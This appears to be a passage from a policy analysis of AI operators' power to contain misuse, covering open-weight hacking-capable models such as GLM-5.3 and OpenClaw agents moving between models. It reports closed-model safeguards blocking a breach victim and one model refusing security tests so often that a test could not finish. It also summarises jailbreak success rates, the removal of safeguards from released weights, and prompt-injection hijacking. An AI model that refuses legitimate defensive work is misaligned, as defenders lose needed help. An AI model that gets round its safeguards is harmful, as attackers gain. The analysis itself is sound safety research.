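These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose people make 100 attempts at something prohibited and 90 of them start on cooperating operators, so *u* = 0.9. If everyone who is blocked gives up, only the other 10 attempts continue. If half of the blocked attempts move elsewhere, 45 more continue, for a total of 55. The operators have the same 90% share in both cases, but substitution halves the number of attempts they prevent, from 90 to 45.

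| Share starting on cooperating operators | Nobody moves (*r* = 0) | One in ten moves (*r* = 0.1) | Half move (*r* = 0.5) | Nine in ten move (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 0.5 | 50% remains | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| *u* = 0.9 | 10% | 19% | 55% | 91% |
| *u* = 0.99 | 1% | 10.9% | 50.5% | 90.1% |

Under the formula, if *u* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5, persuading every other operator to cooperate would reduce what remains from 55% to 50%, while lowering *r* to 0.4 would reduce it to 46%. A small cut in *r* achieves more than an equal rise in *u* whenever *u* + *r* > 1.

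This version of the formula overstates the operators' control because it assumes that they catch everything prohibited. If they catch only half of it, with *u* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5 as before, 77.5% remains. The formula may also understate their control, because it counts an attempt that moves as a complete failure even though the move may delay the user or leave them with a worse model.

Nobody has measured *r* for prohibited activity. Ordinary customers switch easily. Vercel says that changing models on its gateway takes one line of code, and Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that most of the gateway's traffic runs on models less than two months old. But a business that switches to save money may behave differently from a fraudster who has just lost an account.

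An average value of *r* can also hide how the people who matter most behave. Suppose that 80 of the 90 blocked attempts come from opportunists and 10 come from determined criminals. If a quarter of the opportunists and all of the criminals try elsewhere, 30 attempts move. With the 10 that were never blocked, 40 of the original 100 continue. The operators have prevented 60% of the activity but stopped none of the determined criminals. The sanctions on Tornado Cash may have divided its users in a similar way.

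## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and what an open release removes from operators

A user blocked by an operator loses little by switching to an equally good model that is free to download. In 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai published two models that made switching more attractive to anyone who wants to break into computers. GLM-5.2, released in June, was probably the best open-weight model of its time at finding and exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3, released in late summer, came close to a closed model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of the same skill. Together they give a rough measure of how long operators can keep a dangerous capability to themselves.

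### From June to September 2026

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. According to SemiAnalysis, the company posted the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The model has about 744 billion parameters and is far too large to run on an ordinary home computer.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that one day earlier, the US government had restricted two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, and that Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access to the model, which could not happen to anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2.

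Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen (2026) report for Reuters that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 but had trained for longer and on more varied tasks. Z.ai offered it first to selected partners and held the weights back for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

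Z.ai had reason to be careful because the model, which it had rewarded in training for finding security flaws, improved even more at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's score on one exploit test more than doubled, which Z.ai had not intended. The news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also measured more than twice the predecessor's ability. A developer may therefore learn what its model can do only after training, shortly before it has to decide about publishing.

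Z.ai published the weights by early September. It had already conceded that it could not control how people used or modified the model after the release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Which powers end with the download

Publication passes some of an operator's powers from the developer to other hosting companies and ends the rest.

| Power | On Z.ai's own service | On another company's servers | On a private copy |
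|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor requests and replies | Z.ai | The host, if it keeps records | Only the user |
| Refuse a request | Z.ai | The host, if it adds a filter | Only the user |
| Ban a customer | Z.ai | The host, though others may accept the customer | Nobody |
| Patch a weakness found later | Z.ai, for all customers at once | The host, if it installs the new version | The user, if they want it |
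| Withdraw the model | Z.ai | Each host separately | Nobody |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the loss as permanent. Z.ai can release a safer GLM-5.4, but every copy of GLM-5.3 will keep working as before. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards.

Z.ai's plans for GLM-5.3 relied heavily on powers from the first column. The company said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. These measures can still work on its own service, and they may stop people who lack both the hardware to run the model themselves and the patience to look elsewhere. They cannot restrict a user who has the weights, unless Z.ai somehow left the sensitive abilities out of the published version.

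*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful protection against misuse. The study found that the model could build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked against Claude models with safeguards on.

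Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits when open ones look dangerous. But government testers had already found much the same in GLM-5.2. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again.

### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually describe the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model reached the level an open one has now. The lag is also how long operators can expect to have a capability to themselves.

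Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used it in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* to compare the best open and closed models released since January 2026. The open models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch had estimated three months in October 2025. Epoch also has a separate index for security work alone. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry reports that GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached on that index six to seven months earlier.

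The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on servers it controlled. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with this probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

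A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. For the overall score, those results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the task about 91% of the time.

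By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability. In security work it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks and looked for closed models with similar success rates, rather than fitting a common scale. The tasks ranged from problems for a novice to ones for someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. In one, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

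| Estimate | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models | Overall ability | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Leading models since January | Overall ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Security | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 months |
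| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Security | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

In the table, Epoch found open models further behind in security than overall, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. The findings differ partly because Epoch and CAISI tested different models months apart. Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks, as AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 show. An agent that can do each step of a 32-step task may still fail to finish it, though AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked security skill or persistence.

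Easy tests also hide gaps between models. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, leaving almost no room for a difference to show. On an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own test. Developers can train towards public tests, knowingly or not, so an estimate of a model's lag based on those tests is likely to be too short.

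Another difficulty in measuring the lag is that closed models improve in jumps. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released in April 2026, scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's overall index. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same score and was less than five months older, but GPT-5 had reached 150.0 eight months before GLM-5.1. Comparing GLM-5.1 with GPT-5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5 therefore nearly doubles the measured lag. The uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 also runs from about 148 to 157, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. Averages over several models are steadier, but a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

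The jumps may also explain Barry's figure. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3 was January or February 2026, shortly before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview set a much higher standard in April. A model could improve greatly on GLM-5.2, fall a little short of Mythos Preview, and still have a February model as its nearest match.

AISI thinks open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in security narrowed from six to ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026. Epoch's estimate of the overall lag grew slightly over a similar period, from three months to four. Four to seven months is a reasonable working range for large models on rented or professional hardware. The lag is longer for smaller models that run on consumer graphics cards, which Epoch estimated in August 2025 took up to a year to match the frontier.

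These figures compare what the models can do, and CAISI turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure it. A criminal cannot turn those safeguards off, so GLM-5.2 may be more useful to someone whom a closed model refuses, even if it is half a year behind.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 in five months

Suppose a closed model shows a capability that its developer thinks needs containing, so the developer restricts the model to vetted customers. If the usual lag holds, an open-weight model with the same capability appears four to seven months later, and anyone with suitable hardware can then use it unobserved.

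On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Only trusted defenders could use it, through a scheme called Project Glasswing.

GLM-5.2 came out in month 2 and was much weaker than Mythos Preview. CAISI compared the two models on ExploitBench, which presents 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code and measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%.

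In month 3 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. CAISI and AISI tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24% this time, so differences of a few points may be noise. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts.

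Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in month 4 and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, close to CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. The weights were public by month 5. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that in Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In July, AISI had declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made, but within weeks GLM-5.3 had very nearly done so for building exploits.

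Fasano and colleagues say that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during the five months. But finding a flaw protects users only once the software's maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A head start of four to seven months is therefore most useful to organisations that update quickly.

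This is only one case, and AISI warns against generalizing from its security tests to other capabilities. Developers work hard on coding because customers pay for it, and skill at attacking software comes partly from skill at writing it. A dangerous ability with no commercial use might take longer to reach open models.

The lag may also depend on closed developers' defences. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). That would mean Z.ai trained it on those models' answers. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion is unproven. If it is right, operators could lengthen the lag somewhat by detecting customers who collect answers in bulk.

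### When it helps that closed models have moved on

Defenders of operator-based containment can reply that by month 5 the best closed models are better still. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Anthropic's Mythos 5 already scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The claim therefore survives if it is limited to the most capable agents, because the strongest known models at any given moment are closed.

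Whether that protects anyone depends on how the harm arises. Some harms depend on *A* − *D*, the capability available to attackers minus the capability available to defenders. If a software company can search its code with a better model than its attackers have, it should find many of the flaws first. Agents that trade with one another are in a similar position, since an agent that would have outwitted every counterparty in April may be easily outwitted by September. For harms like these, a steady lag preserves the defenders' advantage, and faster progress widens it, because models then improve more in four months.

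Other harms begin once *A* passes a fixed threshold, *T*, and depend little on *D*. From the one complete run of "The Last Ones", CAISI and AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given initial access. A bank's access to Mythos 5 does not protect a small firm with no security staff. For such a firm, keeping the first capable model closed only delays the harm by the length of the lag.

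Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* takes the threshold view to its conclusion. Saxe argues that criminal groups have many different jobs to do and that no single one holds them back, so a fairly good agent that helps with all of them in private could change their business more than a brilliant one they cannot use. Low prices support this argument. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weakest of the three. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, and so may not need the best model.

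However, the threshold can move. The simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a firm with basic monitoring would be harder to attack. If closed models help software makers fix common products, and the fixes install automatically, even small firms benefit. The reply therefore depends more on how quickly the best model's benefits reach people who will never use it than on who owns the model.

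Both kinds of harm would occur in an economy of agents. Market manipulation is mostly a relative harm, because the victims are other traders with agents of their own. Fraud against households is closer to a threshold harm. A model that can deceive a pensioner over the phone will still be able to do so after closed models have surpassed it, unless the pensioner's bank or telephone company introduces better protections.

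### Whether to publish the weights

AISI warns about open-weight models but also lists their benefits. Organisations can run them without sending data to the provider, adapt them to particular jobs and rely on them not to change or disappear. For a hospital with confidential records, these may be reasons to refuse a closed model altogether. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

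Z.ai also argues that restricting models like Mythos leaves small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software without defensive tools that large companies have. An open world, it says, "must also have an open shield". By its own count, GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws by August, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, turned to GLM-5.2 during a security breach after safeguards on closed US models, which could not tell a victim from an attacker, had blocked its requests.

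The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive security tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the security test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that the most capable model is not necessarily the riskiest.

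CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed. The model refused most of the 30 questions CAISI asked with an openly malicious purpose, but it carried out all ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated bad intent, without objection. Both results make sense if GLM-5.2 reacts more to how a request sounds than to what the work could do. Its refusals would then mostly deter criminals careless enough to reveal their purpose. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open-weight models, meaning it was harder to turn against its user with instructions hidden in an email or document. That resistance may matter more than any refusal to an honest person running an agent at home.

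The safeguards on closed models also fail. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least repair their models for every customer once they learn of a jailbreak, but this helps only if they are willing to look for jailbreaks and act on what they find.

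Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer. They disagree about how quickly defences spread, and the Firefox exploits support Papadatos's view.

Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert could find no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does count against the most alarming predictions. But a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, especially when it ran on the attacker's own machines. Axios reports that in August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, researchers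 at the company Dream found open-source agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Others doubt that the models add much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without advanced models. That is reassuring about any single bug, but more people can now find one without spending years learning the skill.

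Governments have so far paid more attention to models that still have an operator. The Next Web reported that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing security risks covered certain closed models and, so far, no open ones. Developers of open models could adopt a similar scheme, and Z.ai's two-week delay was a modest start. They could also wait to release the weights until defenders had used the model for several months, or keep the strongest version closed, as Alibaba already does with some of its Qwen models. Only a handful of companies currently publish weights for models near the frontier, so their choices could lengthen the lag considerably.

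## OpenClaw and what happens when an operator withdraws access

OpenClaw, the open-source harness, can run on a downloaded model such as GLM-5.3 or on a closed one, so its users can change the model and keep the rest of the agent. In early 2026, Google and then Anthropic restricted the use of their models through OpenClaw. These restrictions are a rare chance to see what an agent loses when an operator withdraws its owner's access, although neither company was trying to contain an agent economy.

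Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it after Anthropic complained that the name sounded too much like Claude. It had 247,000 stars on GitHub by 2 March 2026, and an estimated 135,000 copies were running a month later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and handed OpenClaw to a foundation that OpenAI supports. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes a second version, released in September, with a simpler setup.

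### What an OpenClaw agent is made of

OpenClaw runs on a computer that its user owns or rents. The user messages it through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can browse the web, run commands, manage files and send emails. It can also act between messages through a repeating loop called the heartbeat.

Most of what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is in a folder of text files called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists separate files for operating instructions, the agent's personality and lasting memories, along with a dated log for each day. The workspace also holds skills, reusable instructions for particular kinds of task. A second folder holds settings, logins and records of past sessions. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, likewise found the agent's memory in plain text files and a small database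 on the user's machine.

| Part | Where it is | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Model connection | Settings on the user's machine; a hosted model itself runs on its operator's servers | The model's operator, or nobody if the model runs locally |
| Instructions and personality | Text files in the workspace | Only the owner |
| Memory | Text files in the workspace, with a local database for searching them | Only the owner |
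| Skills | Local folders; users can get more from ClawHub, a community collection | Only the owner, once installed |
| Credentials (keys and logins) | A local database | The company that issued each one |
| Messaging accounts | Login details on the user's machine; messages on the platform's servers | The messaging platform |

OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* warns users that the operator of a hosted model still receives whatever the agent sends to the model, including the instructions. With a local model, the prompts stay on the user's machine, but the messages still pass through WhatsApp or Telegram.

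OpenClaw also has safety controls that can run commands in an isolated container and hold a risky action until a person approves it. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the project's aim of keeping AI "within governable physical boundaries". But the owner can remove these controls, so they do little to protect anyone except a careful owner.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's code from June 2026, reports that the running model can use one of its tools to change which model handles the session, so the switch may not need the owner's attention. It would presumably still require a working connection to the new model.

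### Anthropic's price change and Google's bans

Until April 2026, many people ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, which cost $20 to $200 a month and came with a usage allowance. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting them use that allowance through OpenClaw and said the same rule would soon apply to every outside harness. The subscriptions still covered Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. OpenClaw users could still use every Claude model if they paid per token, either as "extra usage" on top of their plan or through the API. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage.

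Anthropic gave cost and capacity as its reasons. Its notice to subscribers, reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, says that outside harnesses put "an outsized strain on our systems". Anthropic had priced the subscriptions for people who type a question and read the answer, while an agent may work all day. Outside harnesses also used computing power less efficiently. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026), Claude Code is designed to reuse text that the model has already processed, but many outside harnesses made the model process it again.

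Reports of the price increase vary widely. The Next Web reports that some users faced bills 10 to 50 times as high as before, and that a single agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices. That can't be typical. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst and self-described demanding user puts the cost at $25 to $50 a day. That is roughly $750 to $1,500 a month, or four to eight times the price of the most expensive individual plan.

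Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed harness and then trying to "lock out open source". He and the investor Dave Morin had asked Anthropic to reconsider but, by their account, only delayed the change by a week. Steinberger was working for a competitor by then, and Anthropic could have refused OpenClaw's requests at any price if it had wanted to drive the harness out. Still, whatever the motive, the change helped Anthropic's own product by making Claude Code far cheaper to use than OpenClaw.

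Anthropic soon changed the rule. By early May, OpenClaw's documentation reported that Anthropic staff had allowed some subscription use again. In mid-May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) treats the credit as a new limit, while VentureBeat treats it as a partial return of access. Anthropic paused the credit on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Use by outside apps would continue to count against ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026).

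Users of other harnesses may have had a different experience. Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) recounts that in July a harness called Pi was still warning users that Anthropic would charge them by the token. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page also forbids developers to route requests through their users' subscriptions, and reserves the right to enforce this without notice. Someone whose agent depends on a subscription login therefore has little assurance that it will keep working.

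Google had acted more harshly in February, when it restricted the accounts of people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its tool for coding with AI agents. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind said the company had seen a surge in "malicious usage" that made the service worse for others, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users*. Business Today's *Google restricts Antigravity users tied to suspicious OpenClaw behaviour* (2026) reports that Steinberger called the bans "draconian" and said he would probably remove support for Antigravity.

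A paying customer on Google's developer forum asked why the company had not slowed down heavy users instead of banning them. The complaint, *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, argues that serious abusers can open thousands of free accounts, while Google is banning people who registered with a work account and a credit card. The customer offers no evidence about the abusers and had an interest in getting the account back. But anyone trying to block harmful agents by closing accounts would face the same problem, because honest customers are the easiest to identify. Google later restored at least some accounts, according to users in another forum discussion, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*.

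### Looking for users who switched

An OpenClaw user who lost cheap access to Claude could pay more, use the agent less or substitute another model. OpenRouter's data seems at first to show a lot of substitution.

OpenRouter ranks the models used through OpenClaw by the number of tokens they process over 30 days. In its *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026), which covers the month to early May, Z.ai's GLM 5 Turbo came first with 885 billion tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third and Claude Opus 4.6 fifth. The four Claude models in the top 20 processed about 23% of that group's tokens. By 4 December, no Claude model was in the top ten, according to OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was tenth, and the other nine models came from StepFun, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Nvidia, which all publish weights for some of their models.

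The evidence does not support attributing this to Anthropic's decision in April. The May ranking covers a period almost entirely after the change, and the page OpenRouter published in late February ranked models only across all applications, so there is no baseline. Claude's share of all OpenRouter traffic had also been falling for a long time. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) puts it at about 25% in spring 2025 and 12% by mid-April 2026. The number of Claude tokens grew more than fivefold, but developers' use of cheaper models grew faster.

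The larger problem is that this data did not include the users who lost subscription access in April, because they had connected OpenClaw directly to Anthropic. If one of them moved to Kimi through OpenRouter, the rankings would show new use of Kimi and no loss for Claude. If another began paying for Claude by the token through OpenRouter, Claude's figures would rise. When Anthropic let subscribers use their plans with outside apps again, some may have gone back to connecting directly, which would make Claude look less popular in December than it was.

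OpenRouter's totals for OpenClaw are no easier to interpret. OpenRouter's *Productivity Rankings* listed 853 billion tokens on 2 April, and its *CLI Agents Rankings* listed 240 billion on 4 May. Neither page states the period it covers, so the difference doesn't establish that usage collapsed immediately after the change. The top 20 models in the May ranking processed about 7.8 trillion tokens in a month, or 260 billion a day, so the 240 billion was probably for one day and the 853 billion for a longer period.

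Comparing the two versions of OpenRouter's OpenClaw page is safer. The total was 6.95 trillion tokens in late May and 10.5 trillion in early December. These appear to be monthly figures, since the ten leading models in December processed 8.5 trillion that month alone. Over the same period, the number of models in use rose from 390 to 504. People who reached OpenClaw's models through OpenRouter were therefore using OpenClaw more heavily and choosing among more models, but the totals do not show whether any particular person had left Claude.

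Individual accounts are better evidence that users switched models, though not of how often. The Forrester analyst had come to rely on an OpenClaw assistant for exercise coaching, family obligations and work, and did not want to give it up when the price rose. The analyst took a colleague's advice and redirected the assistant's requests through OpenRouter to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, which cut costs by a factor of about 20. The assistant continued to work, and the analyst kept the Claude subscription for serious coding.

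The analyst had first looked into running a model at home, but a gaming computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory was not an immediate solution, and Apple's desktop computers with 256 gigabytes had a waiting list of about five months. Switching to another hosted model took much less effort, so the analyst's agent moved from one operator to another and stayed within operators' reach.

Some users moved, or threatened to move, to another closed model. OpenClaw's *OAuth* guide says that OpenAI explicitly supports using its subscriptions through outside harnesses, and Axios describes OpenAI courting Anthropic's unhappy customers in May. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that some developers run Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, with cheaper models from other companies, including OpenAI.

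None of this evidence can be used to estimate *r*, the share of blocked activity that continues elsewhere, for a real case of containment. Anthropic's customers could stay by paying more, so some who would have moved after an outright ban didn't need to. But competitors were eager to take Anthropic's customers, whereas several operators might refuse a fraudster's work, particularly if they share information about abuse.

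A price increase also affects different people than a ban does. It discourages hobbyists whose agents save them a few minutes a day, while a criminal whose agent earns thousands of dollars may barely notice. It could still help against harms that depend on volume, such as a flood of automated trades that each make a tiny profit, as long as no cheaper model can do the same work.

### The same workflow on two models

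User reports are not enough to separate the effect of changing the model from the effects of other changes made at the same time. In *WebAgents*, Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the model by running the same workflows on a local model and on one that OpenAI hosts. The researchers, from the Università della Svizzera italiana and MIT, want people to be able to publish an agent once and let others run it with any model they choose.

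Their system separates three jobs that one company often does. A creator writes the agent as a package, a host makes the package available for download, and the user's own software runs it. The package contains a workflow, instructions, descriptions of the tools it needs and rules for checking its output. It contains no executable code or passwords, and it cannot give itself permission to do anything.

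The user's software, which Fenoglio and colleagues built on OpenClaw, first checks that the package matches its creator's digital signature. The user then decides whether to trust that creator and chooses a model, tools, permissions and spending limits. The software records these choices in a fixed plan and checks them again just before the work starts. If anything has changed, it does not start the work. It also does not replace the chosen model without the user's approval.

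Fenoglio and colleagues tested three packages. One planned a 25-minute meeting, another searched for research papers and drafted a literature review, and the third looked up flights and fare rules at a fictional airline. Each package ran once on Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, and once on GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, with the same task and permissions both times.

| Workflow | Qwen3-30B, local | GPT-5.6 Luna, hosted |
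|---|---|---|
| Meeting agenda | 154 seconds, 11,346 tokens | 29 seconds, 5,198 tokens |
| Literature review | 1,490 seconds, 100,352 tokens | 418 seconds, 68,398 tokens |
| Flight search | 82 seconds, 11,577 tokens | 19 seconds, 7,716 tokens |

All six runs finished, and the two runs in each pair made the same number of calls to the model and to outside tools. The local model took about four to five times as long and used roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens. Some of the delay must come from the hardware, but the test did not separate the effects of the hardware and the model. The hosted runs cost between about one cent and 20 cents each, so saving money would be a weak reason to run such small jobs at home. Someone who wanted privacy or had been banned by OpenAI might accept the delay.

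The packages ran unchanged on both models only after Fenoglio and colleagues had adjusted the workload, deadlines, budgets and instructions. Earlier versions failed on the local model because their creators had set deadlines with faster hosted models in mind. The local model also exceeded its token budgets and output limits. A workflow that its creator has tested only on a powerful hosted model may need similar repairs before it can run on a local one.

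The study also did not compare the quality of the answers. The software checked their structure, such as whether the agenda items added up to 25 minutes, but a weak literature review can pass such checks. The study ran each combination once, which is too few times to estimate how often the local model would fail. All the runs used the same OpenClaw-based software, so they tested a change of model but not of harness.

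Fenoglio and colleagues put more effort into testing the safety checks. They tried 716 ways to break the rules, such as altering a package after the creator signed it, using a model that was not in the plan or exceeding a budget. The software blocked every one and accepted all 295 legitimate requests. When the researchers disabled the checks on the model's output, the software caught only 77.5% of the violations. These tests used simulated models and services and covered only the meeting and literature packages.

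The results are encouraging for a user who wants to run a stranger's package safely. They are much less useful to a government that wants to restrain the user, because Fenoglio and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the software on the user's machine.

### What moves with an agent

An OpenClaw owner who changes models keeps the agent's instructions, personality, memories and installed skills, because they are ordinary files that a different model can read. The tools and messaging accounts also stay connected. The agent may seem like the same assistant with slightly different habits to people who write to it on WhatsApp. Moving the agent to another computer takes longer, but mainly involves copying the workspace and pointing OpenClaw to the copy.

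The new model may not use those files as well as the old one did. A weaker model can read an instruction and still fail to follow it through a long task, which is why the Forrester analyst moved the personal assistant but left the coding with Claude. For the same reason, an operator with a clearly better model keeps some influence over people who need it. The operator never had much influence over simple jobs such as sorting files or sending reminders.

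Some features of a hosted model stay with its operator. Certain closed models save their reasoning in a form that other models cannot read. According to OpenClaw's *Anthropic* guide, no other model can read the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5. An owner who switches models halfway through a difficult task would keep the files and messages the agent had produced, but the new model might have to work out why the old one had made certain choices. This could cause mistakes or delay. The loss would matter less for an agent that starts a fresh task each day.

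Credentials are easy to copy, but a copy stops working when the company that issued the credential cancels it. OpenClaw's *Auth credential semantics* explains that API keys can pass from one agent to another by default. Logins made through a provider's own sign-in page usually cannot, partly because the provider may accept each renewal code only once. An agent that loses its model key can switch to another model, but switching will not restore lost access to its owner's bank account.

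An agent also keeps its memory files when its owner switches it to another model. These files record what the owner asked for, what the agent tried and what worked, so a person banned by one company can continue at another with those records intact. The first company's logs and suspicions do not transfer with the agent, and unless the two companies share information, the second has no particular reason to watch that customer closely.

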